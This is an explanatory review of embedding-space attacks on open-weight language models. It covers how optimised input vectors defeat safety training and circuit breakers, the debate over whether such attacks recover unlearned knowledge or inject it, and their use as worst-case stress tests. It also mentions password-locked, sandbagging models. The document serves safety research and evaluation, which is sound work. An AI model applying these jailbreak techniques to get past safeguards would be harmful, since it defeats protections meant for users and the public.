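# How much embedding-space attacks matter for open-weight language models

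## What an embedding-space attack is and what it was shown to do

An embedding-space attack gets a language model to produce output that its developers trained it to withhold. The attacker changes the numbers that the model receives in place of words, without changing the model itself. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so the attack matters almost entirely for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) identified the attack as a threat to such models. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reported that it got past the safety training of every model tested.

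How much an embedding-space attack matters depends on who can carry it out and what else that person could do to the model.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and retrieves a row of numbers, a vector known as the token's embedding. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), an early paper on machine-made prompts, writes this step as a mapping from each token x to a vector e(x). All later computation uses these vectors, and the model does not check that they came from the table. If someone supplies a vector that matches no token, the model processes it like any other.

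People first used this technique for benign purposes. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) froze every weight of GPT-2 and trained only a short run of free vectors placed ahead of the input at each layer. They trained about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has parameters, and roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning (further training of the weights) at turning tables of data into sentences. Free vectors at the input are called soft prompts, and an embedding-space attack is a soft prompt with a hostile purpose. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a defensive use, in which slightly adjusting a prompt's embeddings makes the answer safer.

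The attack usually targets safety training, the stage after the main training in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They typically do this by rewarding the kind of answer that people rate higher. The weakness is that developers can train on only a limited number of examples, while *Test-Time Safety Alignment* describes the inputs a model might receive as effectively unbounded.

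Researchers have also used the attack against unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, ideally without changing anything else. An unlearned model is supposed to have no answer to give, whereas a safety-trained model may know the answer and decline to give it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for unlearning on which the ideal result is 1.0, meaning that the model does no better than guessing on the forbidden subject and as well as before on everything else.

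### Who can change what

Saying that an attack "works" means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, what they can access and what resources they have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the US standards institute NIST that aims to standardize the field's vocabulary, classifies attacks in much the same way, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For language models, Schwinn and colleagues (2023) also specified finer details, such as how many tokens the attacker may alter and whether the attack acts on text or on embeddings. They warned that small differences in these details can change the results considerably.

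For embedding-space attacks the part that matters most is access. It comes in three levels.

| What the attacker controls | User of a closed model's API | Person who has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| The input vectors | No | Yes |
| The weights | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning, and on its terms | Yes |

An API lets customers send text to a model running on a company's own machines. The company can see who is using the model and for what (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*), and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt, and nobody can withdraw it.

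The bottom row of the table needs its qualification because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this provider-run service with the unrestricted changes that open weights permit. These customers have some influence over the weights but can't directly control the input vectors, so a higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. Che and colleagues divide attacks slightly differently, into those on inputs, those on a model's internal activations (where they count embeddings) and those on its weights. They call the last two groups "model tampering".

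In practice, hardly anyone has access to a model's embeddings without also having its weights. The attack needs gradients, which are calculated by working backwards through the whole network, and the ordinary way to get them is to have the weights. An embedding-space attacker could therefore usually have retrained the model instead, and much of the disagreement about these attacks stems from that fact.

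### Why vectors are at least as strong as prompts

Control of the vectors is at least as powerful as control of the text. After the lookup, a prompt of n tokens is a list of n vectors with D numbers each, or a single point in a space of n × D dimensions. Every other prompt of n tokens is a point in the same space. Someone who controls the vectors can choose any of those points, and also any of the points in between that correspond to no text.

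Let L be the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output that the attacker wants, and let V be the set of vectors in the embedding table. Then:

lowest L over ℝⁿᴰ ≤ lowest L over Vⁿ

Token embeddings are only some of the vectors an attacker can choose, so the best choice of vectors does at least as well as the best prompt of the same length. Li and Liang had made the same point about benign soft prompts, which they called "strictly more expressive than a discrete prompt".

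Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta used in the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each token as an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Twenty tokens allow 32,000²⁰ different prompts, or about 10⁹⁰. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Each 20-token prompt is an isolated point in a continuous space of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 dimensions.

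The embedding space is usually much easier to search than the space of possible texts, even though it is bigger. The loss has a slope at every point in a continuous space, and one backward pass through the network gives the direction in which each of the 81,920 numbers should move to lower it. The attacker moves them all a little and repeats. An attacker who works in text can't take such small steps, because the only way to change a token is to swap it for another. The slope is only a rough guide to what a swap will do, so the attacker must try many swaps.

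The inequality compares only the best points in each space, and a real search can get stuck before reaching them. It holds for prompts of equal length, so it doesn't rule out a long text beating a short run of vectors. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. And even if some set of vectors breaks a model, there may be no text that does.

When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each attack vector with the nearest real token, the resulting text no longer worked as an attack. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports a result from a defense that fits with this. Its adjusted embeddings were so close to the originals that they decoded back to the original prompt in every case, yet the model's answers changed. Much of what vectors can do seems to depend on values between those of real tokens, which no one can produce by typing text.

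### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Before 2023, most research on attacking chatbots ignored embedding-space attacks, for reasons that Schwinn and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper. Researchers wanted attacks that would also work on closed products such as ChatGPT, which accept only text. Embeddings also differ between models, so vectors that break one model can't simply be moved to another. But someone who wants to produce malware instructions or run a network of fake accounts can use an open-weight model on their own machine, where they can enter embeddings directly and don't need the attack to work on any other model.

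In an embedding-space attack, the attacker takes a request that the model would refuse and adjusts some of its input vectors, or adds extra ones, until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. The attacker then lets the model continue writing, since a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on that way. The vectors can be moved any distance because no one but the attacker needs to see the input. Attacks on image classifiers usually limit the change so that the altered picture still looks normal to a person.

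In the 2023 test, the attack made Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model begin its reply by agreeing, as the attacker wanted, on 100% of the requests, after fewer than nine passes through the network on average. The 100% figure doesn't measure whether anything harmful followed. Some replies repeated one phrase over and over.

The 2024 study is the one people cite, and it was much more careful. Schwinn and colleagues mainly tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that had undergone "circuit breaking", training that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful output. They took their requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used its judge model to decide whether each answer was harmful.

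With a separate set of vectors optimised for each request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for every model, and it did so again on a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The result against the circuit-breaker defence stood out at the time because the defence's developers had reported success rates near zero for almost every attack they tried.

The 100% success rate depends in part on a generous way of counting. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answer at 20 points during each optimisation and counted a success if any of the 20 answers was harmful. As an illustration, if each check had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or almost 99%. The real checks were not independent, since they came from successive stages of the same run. The rule is fair for an attacker at home, who can try as often as they like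 and keep the best answer, but a 100% success rate under it doesn't mean that the attack worked at every check.

In a tougher test, the researchers optimised one universal set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tried it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2, 96.25% for the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 and 97.5% for the circuit-breaker version of Mistral. These results are arguably more informative than the 100%, since they suggest that the vectors were switching off refusal in general. The higher rates for the circuit-breaker models don't show that circuit breakers made them weaker, because the researchers allowed the attack many more optimisation steps against those two models.

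They also ran four leading text-based attacks for comparison. The embedding attack was orders of magnitude faster than all of them, and only one came near its success rate. That text-based attack needs a hand-written template for each model, and none existed for the two circuit-breaker models, so it was not tested on them, though they were the hardest targets.

The comparison with fine-tuning matters more for judging the danger, but there is less evidence for it. It was made only on Llama 2, where 50 steps of fine-tuning removed enough of the safety training to give 88.8% success on the unseen requests. The universal vectors reached the same rate after 9 steps and 91.6% after 20, and training them required no examples of harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues put the memory requirement at "25%", which probably means about a quarter of what fine-tuning took, although it could mean a quarter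 less. They concluded that the attack used fewer resources and was more effective.

A lead of 2.8 percentage points on one model, over one fairly light fine-tuning run, is weak evidence that embedding attacks are stronger than fine-tuning attacks. The saving in steps is more impressive. But the ranking did not hold in Hossain and colleagues' tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where the embedding attack was comparatively mild and used seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

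In a further experiment, the researchers applied the universal vectors to Llama 2 and asked it to write text prompts that would break a model's safety training. It wrote 200 for each unseen request, and the success rate was 43.6%. Without the vectors, the model generally declined to write any, and the rate was zero. So a person with an open-weight model can use an embedding-space attack to produce prompts that anyone could type. The vectors may not be essential, since a model that had lost its refusals in some other way could presumably write such prompts too.

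The study's biggest gap, which its authors acknowledge, is that they did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, or whether forcing the model to agree made it invent more. They did find that perplexity, which is low when text is predictable to a language model, fell under attack, so the answers had not collapsed into noise. That is weak evidence of quality, because repetitive text is also very predictable, and they had noticed a problem with repetition the year before. A fluent answer with a harmful tone can still be useless to the person who asked for it. The results also date from 2024, and most of the models were small even then. The same paper also extracted supposedly unlearned facts from other models, a test in which success depends on the answers being correct.

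Some researchers take the finding as a sign that safeguards trained into a model cannot be enforced once its weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly warns that released models cannot be recalled and that users can bypass their built-in protections. Other researchers answer that anyone able to mount this attack could fine-tune the model instead, which they see as the more practical danger. They consider embedding-space attacks useful mainly as a worst-case test, much as Che and colleagues compare tampering with a model to loading a building well beyond its intended use.

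## Whether the attack recovers unlearned knowledge or supplies it

If a model has really unlearned something, no attack should be able to get it back. So when an embedding-space attack makes an unlearned model answer a question correctly, it is natural to conclude that the unlearning failed. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The unlearned model gets the question wrong when someone simply asks it.
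2. Under attack, the same model gets it right.
3. The attack did not supply the answer.

The first two are easy to measure, but researchers often assume the third, that the attack supplied none of the knowledge. If they are wrong, the model has only repeated information that the attack supplied, a problem called information injection.

How much a failure matters depends on what the unlearning was for. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it, so that the model keeps the knowledge but acts as if it didn't have it. Data protection law may require removal, but suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from giving harmful information. Suppression is less useful in an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the model can try to undo it.

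### What came out under attack

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right keyword. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom without the attack, and Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger with it.

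| Model and method | Tries per question | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding-space attack | 20 or 100 | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling together | Many | 38.2% |

The comparison between 30.9% and 34.5% makes the attack seem to have undone nearly all of the unlearning, but it is uneven because the attacked model had many tries at each question and the original model had only one. (The paper's main text gives 20 tries, while an appendix says that the researchers checked the output at all 100 steps of the optimisation.) The original model would presumably have scored higher with as many tries.

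Repeated sampling is a better comparison. When the unlearned model was asked each plain question 100 times, with its answers varying at random, it got 27.8% of the questions right at least once. The attack beat this by about two questions out of 55. That makes the attack look less special, but it strengthens the case that the model had kept the knowledge, because the plain questions weren't optimised and so can't have supplied the answers.

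Counting an attack as successful if any of its replies is correct lets in some outside knowledge, because the grader uses the known answer to find the correct reply. Picking the right answer out of 100 candidates contributes at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. An attacker who doesn't already know the name of Hagrid's giant spider can't tell which of 100 replies is correct.

The researchers also used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on it and then used two methods to make the model unlearn 1% of the material. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.28 and 0.26 without the attack and between 0.49 and 0.54 with it. This result is harder to interpret, because a fluent sentence about the right author can share many words with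 the reference even if the fact in it is wrong.

### How much an attack can carry in

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They also used TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, so a model that hasn't trained on it can't have learned anything about them. They optimised free input vectors ("soft tokens") until the model produced a chosen answer, and counted how many vectors this took.

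Forcing Llama 2 to produce an answer the attacker already knew took an average of 3.07 vectors on the model that had never seen TOFU, 2.95 on the model trained on it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 on models that had unlearned it by seven different methods. The results for Llama 3 were similar. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with longer optimisation one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The effort needed to force out a known answer therefore doesn't indicate whether the model knows it.

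They then did away with meaning altogether and used random strings of characters, drawn from a set of 94 symbols. A single soft token was enough to force out 150 characters, and ten forced out more than 400. The amount of information in 150 such characters is

150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983 bits,

while choosing one ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys

log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits.

One free vector therefore carried as much information as about 66 ordinary tokens. The model can't have learned these strings in training, so all of that information came from the vector.

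A vector can hold much more information than a token, because a vector is thousands of numbers and a token is one choice from a list. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues note that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. They decoded up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, and the method worked on both random words and natural text. According to *Progressive Cramming* (2026), the practical limit depends partly on the frozen model that turns the vector back into text.

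Ordinary text can carry information in too, though much less per token. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues that put 100 optimised tokens of real text in front of each question. The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that stands in for hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. The attack brought an unlearned model to nearly 55%. With just under 1,300 questions and four options each, Feng and colleagues estimated the information needed to produce that score:

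1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The prefix's 100 tokens could hold about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits. The whole answer key would take about 2,600 bits, but in principle the prefix could hold enough of it to produce that score.

### Where the answers could have come from

A vector may have room to encode an answer, but the attack can't deliberately put the answer there without access to it. Chen and colleagues optimised their vectors for the answer, so their attack had it from the start. Schwinn and colleagues optimised for a generic, agreeable opening to the reply, and checked by hand that these openings didn't give the answer away. If an attacker computes a vector from a model and a phrase that doesn't contain the spider's name, and the model then produces the name, the name almost certainly came from the model. Chen and colleagues are right about audits that aim for a known answer, but their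 result doesn't explain away the Harry Potter result.

Schwinn and colleagues also optimised one universal set of vectors on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and tested it on the rest. With the best of 12 settings, the model answered 12 of 42 questions correctly (28.6%). This figure is flattering, since the worst setting scored 7.1%. A single vector did best, and using 20 lowered the score to 16.7%. If the vectors had been supplying the answers, adding more should have helped, or at least done no harm. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a larger attack fits the opening too closely and spoils the text that follows.

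This defence doesn't cover another experiment in their paper, in which they optimised vectors on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then tested whether Llama 3 could continue 100 unseen passages more accurately. The ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Because the vectors were fitted to the book's own sentences, they could have picked up its names and style without recovering any memorised passage.

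The bit count by Feng and colleagues has a similar weakness. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on fewer than ten questions, so it can't contain the answers to nearly 1,300 unless something in the optimisation had access to them. That is possible because the attack also pushed the unlearned model's internal activity towards that of the original model, which still had the biology knowledge. In theory, knowledge could have passed from the original through the prefix. This couldn't have happened in the embedding-space attack on the Harry Potter model, which used only the unlearned model.

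To show that a prompt can carry knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted to the answers. They used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy, then gave the prefix to the ordinary model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They took this as evidence of injection, and it may well be. But the ordinary model already had some knowledge of biology, and the prefix could have helped it use more of that knowledge. A second prefix, optimised in the same way on a copy that had not been trained on the test, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

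The gains also depended heavily on the form of the question. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. An attack that helps a model choose the right letter without helping it state the fact has recovered little usable knowledge.

### What plain prompts recover

Anyone can read an ordinary prompt and check whether it contains the answer. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried such prompts on models that had each been through one of eight kinds of unlearning. They rephrased WMDP-Bio questions as poems or conversations, translated them, replaced the technical terms, and put filler text in front.

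One kind of filler text was very effective against an unlearning method called ELM. The original model scored 66.5%, ELM lowered the score to about 30%, and adding the filler raised it to 57.3%. The filler had nothing to do with biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. No prompt had a comparable effect on RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject, or on TAR, a method designed to resist tampering.

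Jang and colleagues checked this with probes, small classifiers trained to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. With the filler text in place, the probes recovered the answers from the ELM model but nothing meaningful from the RMU model. TAR's resistance is less impressive because the model had also lost some of its general ability. RMU's good result holds only for the methods they tried, since a little fine-tuning can bring back most of the knowledge RMU seemed to remove.

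Chen and colleagues found similar evidence about the Harry Potter model. When they explored it in a chat format, it output all of the unlearned information in response to prompts they had paraphrased by hand. Together with the repeated sampling, this makes it very likely that the model had kept much of what it was supposed to forget. The embedding-space attack was probably recovering real knowledge in this case, though it wasn't needed to show that the knowledge existed.

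Newer tests also find large differences between unlearning methods. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) applied five methods to Llama 3 8B, which scored 69% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. All five lowered its score on plain questions to between 25% and 33%, so an ordinary test would show little difference between them. Under the most successful attack on each method, the model scored 28% with RMU, 49% with ELM, and between 54% and 62% with the other three. The study excluded one automated attack because its prompts leaked clues or partial answers. Some of the other prompts tested contained solved questions from the forbidden subject, which could supply knowledge as well as recover it.

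RMU's resistance also came with a drop in the model's accuracy on safe questions about closely related biology, from 100% to 26%, so it is hard to call the forgetting targeted.

### The control that would settle it

The best way to tell whether an attack recovers knowledge or supplies it is to run the same attack on a model that never saw the material. This comparison follows from the goal of unlearning, since Ren and colleagues define the ideal result as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forbidden data. If an attack gets 50% from the unlearned model and 45% from the other, only the 5-percentage-point difference is evidence of retained knowledge.

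Chen and colleagues included a model that had never trained on the material as a control, but their attack aimed for the answer itself. Schwinn and colleagues kept the answer out of the attack but did not report a comparison with a never-trained model. Combining the two approaches would be fairly easy on TOFU, because any model that hasn't trained on its invented authors can be the control. It would be much harder for Harry Potter, because almost every language model has trained on text about it. For biology, it would require a model whose developers filtered the material out before training.

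Testing on held-out questions is useful but can mislead when the attack has access to other answers from the same benchmark. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions it hadn't trained on, though knowing about one author shouldn't help with another. They concluded that the benchmark contains patterns a model can exploit. They recommend that researchers test several forms of question and state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may introduce.

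*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had scored almost perfectly on a standard measure of forgetting, yet correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The paper presents this as an example of a forgotten fact coming back, but a model never trained on facts about him could have guessed the answer from his surname.

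Overall, they found that plain-text attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time on unlearned models, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. They also checked ten responses by hand and found that the automatic judge had counted two false answers as leaks and missed one real leak. The 87.5% is a ceiling for the comparison. Measuring how much of the 72.8% reflects memory would also require a floor, which is the success rate on a model that was not trained on data about the authors.

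It is also unclear whether the attack in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) recovers knowledge or supplies it. *REBEL* uses a second language model to search for prompts that bring out hidden answers. The second model is given the answer, can try thousands of prompts for each question, and needs to succeed only once. The success rate reached 60% on TOFU and 93% on WMDP-Bio. But on a test with four options, random guessing would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The search evidently can't force every answer, since it reached only 31% and 33% on WMDP-Bio against two of the six unlearning methods. Still, without a comparison with a model never trained on the material, we can't tell how much of the 93% is recovery. Some researchers still build the answer directly into their tests. For example, one attack in *BLADE* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning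 method, optimises a 20-token suffix to produce the correct answer.

An alternative is to look inside the model without forcing it to say anything. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning. They measured how well each version reveals whether a given text belonged to the forgotten data, and split the original model's information into two parts:

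information in the original = information erased + residual information

The residual part is the information both versions still share. A good deal of it remained even where the usual scores suggested that unlearning had succeeded, and models with more of it were more vulnerable to known attacks. This measurement avoids injecting information through the prompt, but it still needs a control. Some of the shared information may come from the text itself, because a model can often tell a biography of one author from a biography of another without having seen either before. Running the same measurement on a model never trained on the text would show how much.

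## What a worst-case test can show about a model

Che and colleagues compare tampering with a model to overloading a building, following the safety-engineering rule that a system should be tested under at least as much stress as it will meet in use. If a model stays safe when a tester can alter its vectors or weights, its developer has good reason to trust it to stay safe when users can only send prompts. On this view, an embedding-space attack is worth running even on a closed model, though no customer could run one.

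The alternative is to search for prompts that produce bad answers. However many prompts a tester tries, the model might still give a worse answer to one they haven't tried.

An attacker who has an open-weight model can apply the same extra stress as a worst-case test. Even so, Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported pre-release safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

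A tester can use an embedding-space attack to check a claim that a defence works, or to predict how well a model will resist attacks that nobody has tried yet. The evidence for the first use is much better.

### Checking a claimed defence

The best-known case is the circuit-breaker defence, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed as an alternative to teaching refusal. A model that has only learned to refuse can still write harmful text once an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breaking aims at the writing itself. Its training compares the new model's internal activity with the original's, and lowers two losses:

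on harmful text: max(0, cos(original activity, new activity))

on ordinary text: ‖original activity − new activity‖

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the first loss therefore steers the model away from the states in which it used to produce harmful text, and the model tends to write nonsense instead. The second loss keeps everything else as it was.

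Zou and colleagues expected their circuit-breaker defence to work against unseen attacks because it doesn't depend on how an attacker gets the model to produce harmful text. Their tests included an embedding-space attack as a stand-in for the worst case. The defence cut that attack's success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% of requests on Mistral, and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-tested both models and reached a 100% attack success rate. About half of the increase came from strengthening the original attack, which had been too weak. This raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The rest came from counting an attack as successful if any of several responses was harmful.

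The original results already gave reason to doubt the strength of the embedding attack. On the two models without circuit breakers, it did slightly worse than a much cruder method, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% success on three models without circuit breakers. The original attack failed on a fifth of requests against an undefended Llama 3, so it was not yet a worst-case test, and its failures against a defended Llama 3 are hard to interpret.

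The logic of the stress test depends on this. Since vectors are at least as powerful as text of the same length, a model that withstood the best choice of vectors would withstand every such text too. But a tester only ever runs some particular attack, and

measured vector attack ≤ best vector attack.

Unless the tester's attack is close to the best possible one, a low measured score doesn't rule out text attacks that would score higher. A high score disproves the claim that the model resists vectors, however the tester found them.

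Later tests broke most of the defences that image-recognition researchers proposed, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) concluded that anyone who proposes a defence must try an adaptive attack on it, meaning one designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works and no limits except those of the threat model. The paper also suggested running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best. Counting the worst of several responses follows the same reasoning.

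Even a weak embedding attack can reveal vulnerabilities that other attacks miss. Zou and colleagues also tested Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with related methods. The embedding attack had a success rate of 7.9% against it, while every other attack they tried had a success rate of 0%.

The re-test provides less evidence about text attacks. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of GCG, a standard automated text attack, from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3. Finding vectors that break a model doesn't show that those results were wrong, but it is a reason to test stronger text attacks before relying on the results.

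Whether the embedding attack is a fair test depends partly on who has the weights. Zou and colleagues called it "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs" in general. Schwinn and Geisler also called it "unrealistically strong", but they were referring to proprietary models. For a closed model, the attack is only a sanity check. Schwinn's other work presents it as a direct threat to open-weight models, which is consistent with that position. The circuit-breaker models were available for download, so for them the attack was realistic as well as severe.

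### Predicting other failures

To test whether tampering can predict failures under prompts, Che and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then ran 11 attacks on each model, five using prompts and six using tampering, and measured how much each attack raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio. All the attacks were universal, which makes it harder for them to force particular answers.

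The table shows four of the methods, each in its best version. "RR" is circuit breaking applied to unlearning, and RepNoise trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text resembles random noise.

| Model | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
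| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Tampering with the model restored almost everything RR had removed, whereas the best of five prompt attacks gained two percentage points. A developer who tested RR only with prompts would therefore have thought it nearly perfect.

The tampering that did this was mostly fine-tuning. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those examples came from biology papers chosen as non-hazardous, so one step on them can hardly have taught the model the hazardous material. The model must have kept most of that knowledge after unlearning. Che and colleagues summarise their result as undoing unlearning within 16 steps, although their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50.

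The embedding attack was less destructive, but models that revealed more under it also tended to reveal more under the prompt attacks. The same was true of attacks on deeper layers, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on biology text gave something closer to an upper limit on what the prompt attacks could reveal. The better of its two versions did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

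There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these correlations:

- All the models descend from Llama 3 8B, and 64 of them are snapshots from just eight training runs. Che and colleagues themselves decline to treat their p-values as formal tests, because the points aren't independent.
- Prompt attacks predicted one another better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Adding tampering attacks didn't consistently help to predict the average prompt attack. It did help with the worst one, but only modestly, improving the fit from 0.77 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
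- The embedding attack had a cap on how far it could move the vectors, and it altered only a fixed introductory line. The correlation may not hold for the unlimited attack that broke every model in 2024.

The hardest test used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most of the research team had not seen the attack, so the test is closer to the situation the safety-factor argument addresses, where a developer must prepare for something unknown. The correlations were weaker here. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted the private attack's success, but the embedding attack did not clearly do so. Fine-tuning on biology text matched or beat the private attack on 60 of 65 models. When the researchers also switched to the institute's own biology test, tampering results on WMDP-Bio were little help in predicting the results.

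Che and colleagues also repeated the experiment on refusals, with nine versions of Llama 3 that other people had trained, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of prompt attacks. The sample was very small, and it included an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything. That model was also the only one on which fine-tuning failed to beat the best prompt attack. More encouragingly, tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by Haize Labs.

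The safety-factor argument therefore has some support, but the evidence is stronger for fine-tuning as a cautious estimate than for embedding attacks as a forecast. Fine-tuning isn't a guaranteed ceiling either, because no inequality like the one for vectors connects a few steps of retraining with all possible prompts. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) shows how the estimate can fail. It tested models trained to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. Grafting, which makes a fixed change to a model's internal activity, recovered 99% of the hidden ability from an ordinary locked model. With circuit breaking added, the same change recovered −11%, leaving the model worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

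A tester who used only fine-tuning might have concluded that there was little to find. The paper limits its claim to the methods tested, and notes that stronger embedding attacks do get past circuit breakers when the aim is to defeat refusals. This is a decent reason to keep embedding attacks in the test suite even if fine-tuning usually does more damage.

### When every model fails

A developer would learn a lot from seeing a model survive a strong embedding attack, but learns much less from seeing it fail when every other model fails too. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models and scored their answers from 0 to 1 on how far they complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. This is a serious finding about open-weight models as a group, but it doesn't much help someone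 choose between two of them.

A stronger attack can make this problem worse. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on the same four models and 520 harmful requests, and counted a success only when two judge models both classified the answer as harmful.

| Model | GCG (text) | Embedding attack from 2024 | Li and colleagues' embedding attack |
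|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

Under the 2024 attack, Llama 3.2 looks far safer than Llama 2, with an attack success rate 31 percentage points lower. Under the stronger attack, Llama 2 looks safer by four points. The models' overall success rates are similar, but the requests that succeed differ between models, and only 43.5% succeeded on all four.

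These figures also depend heavily on how successes are counted. On HarmBench, Li and colleagues measured a 39.4% success rate for the 2024 attack against Llama 2, while its inventors had reported 100% against the same model. Li and colleagues judged one final answer per request instead of taking the worst of 20, which probably explains much of the gap, though they may also have run the attack differently. For Llama 3.2 on the 520 requests, counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would have given 82.7% instead of 18.1%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), including Schwinn and Geisler, warn that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make fair comparison impossible.

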